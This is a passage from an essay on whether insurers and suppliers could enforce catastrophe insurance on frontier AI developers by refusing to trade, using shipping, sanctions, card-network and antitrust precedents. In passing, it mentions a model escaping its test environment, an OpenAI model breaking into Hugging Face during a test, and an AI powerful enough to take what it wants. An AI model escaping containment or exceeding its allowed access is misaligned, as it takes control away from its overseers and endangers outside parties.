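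This system arose without a treaty. Once the law made shipowners liable, they wanted cover because they could lose their ships. Banks that lent money on a ship, and companies that hired one, also insisted on cover, because an uninsured claim could leave them without the ship. But the private system did not protect victims reliably. Club rules usually required a shipowner to pay a claim before the club would reimburse it. In 1990 Britain's highest court upheld these rules in cases where the owner had gone bankrupt, so the victims got nothing from the clubs.

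In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit rocks off Cornwall and polluted beaches in Britain and France. A treaty that followed in 1969, and its 1992 revision, make a tanker's owner strictly liable for oil spills up to a limit. Any ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or another guarantee, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

The insurer gives the owner a document confirming the cover, and a government uses it to issue a certificate that the ship carries on board. Countries that join the treaty must make sure that ships using their ports are insured, even if a ship's home country has not joined. A shipowner therefore cannot avoid the rule by registering a tanker in a lax country, unless the tanker also stays away from most of the world's big ports. Later treaties extended this approach to spills of a ship's own fuel and to the cost of removing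 wrecks.

The United States required its own, stricter guarantees after the Exxon Valdez spill. In 1994 the big clubs refused to provide them, and people in the industry warned that tankers would stop sailing to American ports. Oil kept arriving because smaller specialist insurers sold the guarantees instead. The clubs therefore could not block the American rule, even though they covered nearly all the world's tankers.

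### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

The clubs' dominance later let governments use insurance to restrict trade. In 2012 the European Union banned its insurers from covering ships that carried Iranian oil, and the United States also pressured insurers. CSIS explains that nearly all the world's major oil terminals require P&I cover, so tankers with Iranian oil could not unload, and their owners stopped accepting the cargo. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012.

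The insurance ban was one of several pressures on Iran's oil exports. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil at the same time, and the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that helped other countries pay for it. Some buyers got round the ban. Japan's government promised to cover tankers for up to $7.6 billion each, while China and India received oil in Iran's own tankers.

The clubs were obeying the law, not choosing to boycott Iran. But the ban would have been much weaker if hundreds of insurers around the world had shared the business.

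On 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, insurers ended protection and indemnity (P&I) war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz. War-risk cover is usually separate from ordinary P&I cover, and the insurer can usually cancel it at a few days' notice. CSIS calls the withdrawal a major factor in keeping ships away, because the financial risk became too high for their owners. But Iran was also attacking ships with missiles and drones and laying mines, so many owners would have stayed away even with insurance. The insurers withdrew to protect their own money, not to enforce a rule against shipowners.

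### Banks that demanded terrorism cover

A mortgage on an office tower usually requires the owner to keep it insured, since the lender could lose its collateral if the building burned down. When insurers excluded terrorism from their policies after September 2001, some owners could no longer meet the terms of their loans, and new projects stalled.

The Real Estate Roundtable, which represents big property companies, reported in 2002 that a lack of terrorism insurance had stalled or cancelled $15.5 billion of projects in 17 states. The group was lobbying Congress for help, and a recession had already reduced demand for offices, so the true effect was probably smaller.

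Lenders made terrorism insurance almost mandatory for big buildings, though no law required it. They did not need to coordinate, because each was protecting its own loan. But they could not make insurers sell it, and it became widely available again only after Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act.

CSIS describes a milder version of this practice as routine. Business customers often refuse to hire a supplier that can't prove it has the relevant insurance. Like the cloud company in the previous section, they may fear being sued in the supplier's place.

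### Card networks' security rules

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks make shops protect customers' card numbers, and published a common security standard in 2004. They require precautions rather than insurance, but they enforce the requirement by threatening to exclude shops. A network does not deal with most shops directly, so it fines the bank that processes a shop's payments, and the bank passes on the fine or drops the shop. Mastercard also runs a list of shops that banks have dropped, which other banks check before they accept a new customer. A shop normally stays on the list for five years.

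Small shops show that they comply by filling in a yearly questionnaire, while the biggest hire an outside assessor. Visa said that more than three-quarters of its largest American merchants met the standard by the end of 2007. But in 2008 hackers stole the details of more than 100 million cards from Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor, even though it had passed the assessment.

No government told the card networks to write these rules, though a few American states, including Nevada, later put the standard into law. Much of the enforcement relies on contract law, since banks and shops have agreed in writing to the fines.

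The networks also used their power against competitors. Visa and Mastercard barred their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards. The US government sued in 1998, and the courts struck down the ban. Caplan and Stringham cited the card networks as an example of companies cooperating without becoming a cartel, but the example is weakened because it took an antitrust case to stop the networks from shutting out their rivals.

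### What refusal did and what governments did

| Case | Who refused to deal | How they found out | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maghribi traders | A cheat's associates, and perhaps the wider group | Letters and gossip | Courts registered partnerships and settled some disputes |
| Champagne fairs | The count, by banning a city's merchants | Complaints to his wardens | Ran the courts, seized goods and jailed debtors |
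| Diamond dealers | Members of the club and foreign exchanges | Public notice of unpaid awards | Courts can enforce the arbitrators' awards |
| Shipping | Ports, banks and companies that hire ships | Certificates of insurance | Made owners liable, required cover for spills and let victims claim from insurers |
| Terrorism cover | Banks | Insurance documents | Took on most of the largest losses so that insurers would sell cover |
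| Card security | Banks that process payments | Yearly assessments and a shared list | Enforced the contracts and stopped one abuse |

Where private refusal to trade worked with little help from governments, it mostly protected the people who refused. Diamond dealers protect their own stones, banks protect their loans, and card networks protect themselves and their members from the cost of fraud. Shipping is the only one of these cases in which refusal protects large numbers of strangers, and there governments had to require the insurance and give victims a right to claim on it.

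The successful cases also have four practical features in common, though none has all of them to the same degree.

Most of these cases depended on a small number of gatekeepers. The International Group of P&I Clubs has 12 clubs, and a handful of networks handle most card payments. The banks that demanded terrorism cover were an exception, but each had its own reason to insist.

Proof was also easy to check. A port official can read a ship's certificate in a minute, and a diamond dealer only has to look at the club's notices. Such proof is useful only if it is accurate, and Heartland's assessment shows that a document can be genuine and still give a poor idea of the risk. Checking whether a ship has insurance is much easier than checking whether a company is secure, which is an advantage for a rule that requires only insurance.

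The people who obeyed also expected to keep dealing with those who might exclude them. A tanker must enter port on every voyage, and a shop takes card payments every day. In the model of the fairs, the threat of exclusion failed when deals became less frequent, and Richman's account of the diamond trade suggests that the same can happen in a real industry when future business shrinks.

Finally, those shut out had no good alternative. The threat weakened when they did, as when smaller insurers sold the American guarantees and when Japan's government covered tankers itself. From December 2022, the G7 countries allowed their insurers to cover ships carrying Russian crude oil only if the oil sold below a set price. Russian sellers and their partners responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of hundreds of mostly old tankers, many of them insured outside the International Group. Norwegian authorities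 investigated one company, Ro Marine, for issuing insurance papers to such tankers without a licence. The restrictions made it more expensive for Russia to sell its oil but did not stop the sales. They also moved part of the trade onto older ships with less reliable insurance, so if one of them spills oil on a coastal town, there may be nobody able to pay for the damage.

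## Could refusal to trade hold a leading AI developer to the requirement?

Refusal to trade has worked best where a few gatekeepers controlled something everyone needed, and the AI industry looks similar. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models, TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and a handful of cloud companies rent chips out. But several of these suppliers own shares in the developers or build rival models, and none appears to ask a developer to prove it could pay for a catastrophe.

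### Who could refuse

| Who could refuse | What the developer would lose | Their own interest in the developer | Do they ask for proof of AI cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | New chips, though it would keep its old ones | Sales and, for Nvidia, shares | Apparently not |
| Cloud companies | Rented computers, within days | Sales, shares and sometimes rival models | Apparently not |
| Business customers | Revenue | They rely on the models | Sometimes, to protect themselves |
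| App stores and card networks | Subscriptions from the public | Commission and fees | Apparently not |
| Lenders | Money for data centres | Repayment | They usually want the building insured |
| Shareholders | New capital | The share price | No, though companies must disclose serious gaps |
| Insurers of directors | Protection for executives | Premiums | They ask how the company manages AI |

Cloud companies could act fastest. Training a model with 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would keep 10,000 chips busy for about four months if each chip did a quadrillion (10¹⁵) useful calculations a second. A cloud company knows which customers rent that many chips, and could ask for proof of insurance before the work started.

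Cloud companies have cut off customers before. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, over violent posts, and Parler went offline for about a month. But Parler was a small customer, and Amazon did not need it to succeed. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, and both Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic. If a cloud company owned 10% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion, and cutting off service reduced the developer's value by a tenth, the cloud company would lose $15 billion on its shares, as well as its sales to the developer.

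Those shares also give the cloud company a reason to want the developer to be careful, and a way to press for it without a boycott. But the most the company can lose on the shares is their value, so its incentive doesn't reflect most of the harm in a trillion-dollar accident.

A refusal by Nvidia would hurt a developer more slowly, because the developer could keep using the chips it had. Nvidia also has a lot to lose, since in 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Only TSMC could cut off a developer's supply of chips from Nvidia's main rivals as well, because it also makes chips for AMD, Google and Amazon. But to do that, it would have to control whom its customers supply.

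Business customers could take away a developer's revenue, but thousands of them would have to act, and each would give up a good product. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* advises them to settle by contract who pays for AI accidents, and to check "additional insured" clauses, which add one company to another's policy. Such a clause protects the customer, but if an AI agent hacked a hospital that had signed no contract with anybody involved, the hospital would have no rights under it.

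Customers of smaller AI companies can ask for a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that AIUC publishes and links to insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced a certificate and a policy in early 2026. The standard is mainly useful for companies that sell agents to businesses, and AIUC's coverage limit of $50 million is far less than the harm a frontier model might do.

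Governments are large customers too. American federal purchasing rules have long required some contractors to hold at least $500,000 of general liability cover. The White House's April 2025 instructions to agencies on buying AI deal mainly with other matters, such as data ownership and how to avoid depending on one seller.

A customer that did ask for proof of cover would need to read the policy. According to Bloomberg Law, some AI policies cover only models the policyholder has declared, used for their declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems the policyholder can't explain. The black-box exclusion might apply to every frontier model, since Anthropic accepts that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

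App stores and card networks could make it hard to sell subscriptions to the public, but business customers could still pay by bank transfer.

Investors seem unlikely to insist on insurance. According to Bloomberg Law, they ordered six times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, despite its warning that it might not be able to insure against a catastrophe. Limited liability caps their losses, and they share in any profit from going uninsured.

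Funds that own a slice of every listed company have a better reason to care. The world's listed shares are worth well over $100 trillion, so a developer worth $1.5 trillion is about 1% of such a fund, and an AI disaster could hurt the other 99%. These funds can vote and complain, but a fund that promises to track the whole market can't easily refuse to buy one company's shares.

Lenders to data centres worry mainly about the building and the rent. Insurers like this business as well. The broker Aon calls AI data centres "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity", according to the Hindustan Times. An insurer might therefore be reluctant to fall out with a developer.

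### Could directors' insurance enforce a voluntary promise?

On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Under the accord, a company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It would also hire an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports.

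The accord contains no duty to insure. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it also creates no legal requirement, penalty or supervising agency, though Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former member of the US committee that reviews foreign investment notes that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" take the steps in the accord. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to agree on standards.

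David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, suggested that insurance could help enforce the accord. According to the Hindustan Times, he wrote on social media that an insurer could, in some circumstances, use a safety problem reported inside a company under the accord to deny directors' and officers' (D&O) cover. D&O cover pays when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders personally.

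The threat would probably depend on what the directors knew. Suppose a developer's auditor tells the board committee that a model can escape its test environment, and the directors do nothing. The model escapes, the share price falls and shareholders sue. The insurer could refuse to pay if the policy excluded problems the directors already knew about, or it could argue that the company had misdescribed its safeguards when it applied. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the lawyer David Halbreich explains how such descriptions can become promises that an insurer uses to deny a claim. Insurers now ask for test results and rules on when a human must approve what an AI does.

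Refusing to insure a developer's directors is a clever way around limited liability, because executives care a great deal about their own houses and savings. One weakness is that a company that can pay usually covers its directors' legal costs itself, so losing the insurance matters most when the company is bankrupt or the law forbids it to pay. *Nvidia's Insurance Blind Spot* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Nvidia has up to $900 million of cover for its directors and none for itself. That cover is small for a company whose shares lost more than 200 times as much value in one day in November 2026.

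The threat could also discourage honest reporting, because directors who could lose their cover over a written warning would have a reason to prefer an auditor who does not write one. None of the money would go to the people the AI hurt, because this insurance covers claims against the developer's leaders, not what the developer owes bystanders.

An insurer could instead refuse to cover directors unless the company also held liability cover for AI accidents. That would be close to what Soares imagined. It would need no agreement between insurers, since an uninsured accident could lead to a lawsuit against the directors, which their insurer might have to pay for. But insurers seem to be protecting themselves in a different way. National Law Review's *The Evolving Contours of Artificial Intelligence as a D&O Exposure* (2026) reports that they have started to exclude AI from directors' policies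 or lower the limits.

Sacks thinks developers already have a strong financial reason to slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes a post of 13 September in which he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so this incentive is weaker for larger disasters.

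### Agreed limits on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes its two principles. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Neither the principles nor the post on X in which Altman announced the idea include a duty to insure or a penalty for a developer that breaks a limit.

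The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier proposed that developers commit to staying below a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He didn't say what the first limit should be, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

Insurance could provide the missing penalty. An insurer could write the limit into the policy, so that a developer would lose its cover if it exceeded the limit without approval. If suppliers also required cover, the developer would lose its computers too. A measured limit would suit an insurer better than a promise to be careful, because both sides could check whether the developer had exceeded it.

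Mandatory insurance might also help with OpenAI's complaint that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. An insurer that covered several developers would know their standards and could hold them all to the same limit. But insurers would have to be willing to cover them, and no insurer sells policies large enough that losing one would be a disaster for a developer.

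### Developers that could ignore a boycott

How much a developer would pay to avoid a boycott depends on how soon it would hurt. The impatient developer in the earlier example values next year's dollar at 50 cents and would lose $5 billion a year if half its trade stopped. If the loss would begin *n* years after it dropped its cover, the most it would pay in premiums is:

*c = $5 billion × 0.5ⁿ a year*

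This developer would pay up to $4.7 billion to avoid being cut off by a cloud company that could act within a month. It would pay only about $0.6 billion if the loss took three years to arrive, as it might if a chip maker stopped selling to it. The illustrative $10 billion policy costs $900 million, so the cloud company could make the developer buy it, but the chip maker could not.

A race between developers makes slow punishments even weaker. David Robinson, who led safety work at OpenAI until he resigned, said the time between model generations "is measured in weeks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). A developer that valued next year's dollar at only 20 cents would still pay up to $4.4 billion to avoid losing its trade within a month, but only $0.2 billion if the loss came in two years. Leading developers will also accept some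 delay. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

The formula overstates how well boycotts work in one way, because it assumes that suppliers carry out the threat. In a race, a supplier that owns part of the leading developer would also lose by slowing it down.

A developer that used its models only internally, perhaps to speed up its own research, would have no customers to lose, but it would still need computers and money. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend about $900 billion, more than eight times what it was raising from investors in late 2026, so it must keep selling products or finding new investors. But outsiders would find it harder to see what a developer was doing if it kept its models internal, and a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face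 during a test.

A boycott would put less pressure on a developer that owned its chips and cloud. Google designs its own AI chips, runs them in its own data centres and pays for them with money from advertising. It also owns an app store and rents computers to other developers, so it would be one of the companies needed to enforce any boycott. Google depends on TSMC to make its chips, but TSMC would have to risk losing one of its biggest customers, and Google could keep using the chips it had. Google can also pay for a $20 billion accident itself, so its suppliers would have little selfish reason to demand a policy of that size.

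Open weights also weaken a boycott, because people can run a published model without trading with its developer. Sites that host models could ask for proof of insurance before publication. That might work for a company that wanted a respectable launch, but it would not stop someone from posting the files elsewhere.

Foreign rivals would often lose little if American suppliers refused to trade with them. A Chinese developer with Chinese customers and chips could ignore an agreement between those suppliers. Even governments struggle to cut off foreign buyers. The National Law Review reports that US authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, over whether it sent restricted chips through affiliates in Southeast Asia. Private suppliers would have fewer powers to investigate than governments do. If the agreement raised costs only for its members, it could also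 move business to developers outside it, much as oil restrictions moved trade to the shadow fleet of tankers.

The hardest case is a developer whose AI becomes so useful that the developer has little need for anyone else's goods. It might design its own chips, run its own businesses or take what it wanted. Nobody could then punish it by refusing to trade, so the threat of refusal has to work before the developer reaches that point.

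Suppose a patient developer values next year's dollar at 90 cents and expects to reach that point in two years. If a boycott would start after one year, the developer would pay up to $2.4 billion a year for cover, because it would still lose a year of trade by refusing. If it could hide that it was uninsured for two years, it would pay nothing. Even a very capable AI would need electricity and factories, most of which would belong to other people, but a government that wanted the AI for its armed forces might provide them.

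By refusing to trade with uninsured developers, cloud companies could therefore make many of them buy an ordinary policy, particularly those that rent their computers. Refusal would do little to make a leading developer pay for the risk of extinction, since the $24 billion a year in the earlier example is nearly 30% of Anthropic's annual sales rate in October 2026. A developer that expected to dominate the world economy would have a strong reason to look for other suppliers.

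### What antitrust law would allow

An American company can normally refuse to deal with someone if it decides alone, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1919 in a case about the soap maker Colgate. It is riskier for several companies to agree to refuse. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a business injured by such an agreement can sue for three times its losses.

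Soares's trade agreement looks a lot like a boycott that the court struck down in 1941. American dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. They kept a list of offending shops, set up tribunals and fined members who broke the agreement. The court ruled that the boycott would be illegal even if copying was against the law. Suppliers therefore couldn't defend a boycott just by proving that an uninsured developer was wronging its neighbours.

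Courts have become more flexible since. In a 1985 case about a cooperative of stationery shops that had expelled a member, the Supreme Court ruled that judges should usually weigh an expulsion's effects on competition rather than condemn it automatically. But judges can still condemn one automatically when the group controls something that businesses need in order to compete, and an agreement between Nvidia and the main cloud companies might well meet that test.

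Suppliers could not defend a boycott just by saying it is for safety. In 1978 American engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, and the US Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act does not allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable. Suppliers would do better to argue that insurance makes the market work properly, because it makes developers pay costs that now fall on other people. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that.

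Setting standards can also break the law if competitors control the process. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of the national electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that this lobbying was not immune from antitrust law. A group of large AI developers that set a $20 billion insurance minimum to shut out start-ups could face a similar lawsuit.

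The safest arrangement would let each supplier decide for itself. Insurers could run a public register of insured developers, and a cloud company could choose to rent computers only to those on it. An independent body could also publish a standard that any developer could meet, with a right of appeal. When Parler sued Amazon in 2021, the judge refused to order Amazon to take it back, partly because there was almost no evidence that Amazon had agreed with a competitor to drop it.

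The most dangerous term would be the duty to cut off anyone who kept trading with an uninsured developer. Without it, the agreement would mostly rely on companies that had their own reasons to refuse to trade with the developer.

The accord's promise of regular meetings may give the companies some protection from antitrust suits. The blogger thezvi, in *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*, calls the promise close to an antitrust waiver in practice, because the White House is unlikely to attack companies for discussing standards it asked them to discuss. But the Justice Department and others could still sue. Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI that they needed no suspension of antitrust law because each could slow down by itself. That is correct for a company acting alone, but it does not help companies that agree to punish a rival.

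The political protection is also narrow. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, Andrew Ferguson has described the developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers. Some of the companies don't want shared rules either. Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but opposed a standards group that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. The heads of AMD and Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting on the accord but did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

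A lawsuit can end a boycott long before a court rules on it. In August 2024 Elon Musk's social network X sued an advertisers' alliance, accusing it of organizing a boycott, and the alliance closed within days. Musk also controls xAI, which could be a target if suppliers began refusing to trade with uninsured developers.

### Why Soares turned to states

Soares campaigns for a halt enforced by states, rather than for his trade agreement, because Earth lacks the "coordination machinery" for the agreement. He wrote in 2023 that Earth has states instead. He thought the private system could still work if insurers disagreed with him about the exact odds, since any premium based on a sizeable risk of losing the future would be enormous.

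He had spent years on technical research partly because he doubted that government action would work. When the research made little progress, he turned to governments as a last resort. He cites nuclear weapons as a danger on which states have managed to cooperate. In the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), he was still calling on the United States, China and other countries to act together.

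The evidence since then mostly supports his doubts about private enforcement. Suppliers have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars with developers that admit they may be unable to insure against a catastrophe. Some of the obstacles are commercial and legal. A cloud company could easily ask for a certificate of insurance, but suppliers lack a reason to ask, and the law makes it risky for them to give one another a reason.

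States can act much faster. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* reports that in June 2026 the US government revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model, because of security fears, and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. It also complains that nobody, including the government, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

### Laws that suppliers help to enforce

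A legal mandate could require suppliers to refuse uninsured developers, without asking them to organize a boycott. The law would set the minimum cover and require insurers to enter each policy in a public register. Cloud companies would have to check the register before renting out more than a certain amount of computing, and chip makers would have to check it before filling large orders. The government would fine a supplier that served an uninsured developer. Banks already have to check their customers' identities under similar rules.

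A law requiring suppliers to refuse uninsured developers would remove the temptation to break the boycott, because every supplier would face the same fine. It would also solve most of the antitrust problem, since suppliers would be obeying a law and not an agreement among themselves. Developers that used their models only internally would need insurance too, as long as they rented or bought their computers. Officials would have to inspect developers that owned their own chips and data centres, such as Google, because those developers could not credibly check themselves.

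The scheme would still rely on some force, because the government can make an unwilling supplier pay a fine. But officials would rarely need to raid a laboratory or arrest a researcher. Soares might accept that as a step towards his trade agreement. A strict believer in non-aggression would object that the supplier, like the developer, has attacked nobody.

A government could also sign contracts with individual developers. The US committee on foreign investment negotiates agreements in which companies promise to reduce a risk to national security. By law, each agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The White House accord would not meet those requirements. A promise to hold a stated insurance policy would be much easier to verify than a promise to have "robust" controls, if the insurer had to report any cancellation.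 The promise would be effective only if the policy was large enough to matter and did not exclude catastrophes.

Governments could reach foreign developers by agreeing to refuse trade together. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a group of exporting countries began to agree on conditions for selling nuclear equipment. That group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to any country outside the five recognized nuclear powers unless international inspectors can check all of that country's nuclear sites. But in 2008, under pressure from the United States, the group made an exception for India.

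The chip industry has fewer suppliers than the nuclear industry. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a few firms in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States use them. These countries' governments could block chip sales to any country that did not require frontier developers to carry insurance. China could use its existing chips and make more of its own, and it might see the condition as an excuse to hold it back. The United States would also have to adopt the requirement first, because it has some of the biggest frontier developers and does not require them to carry insurance.
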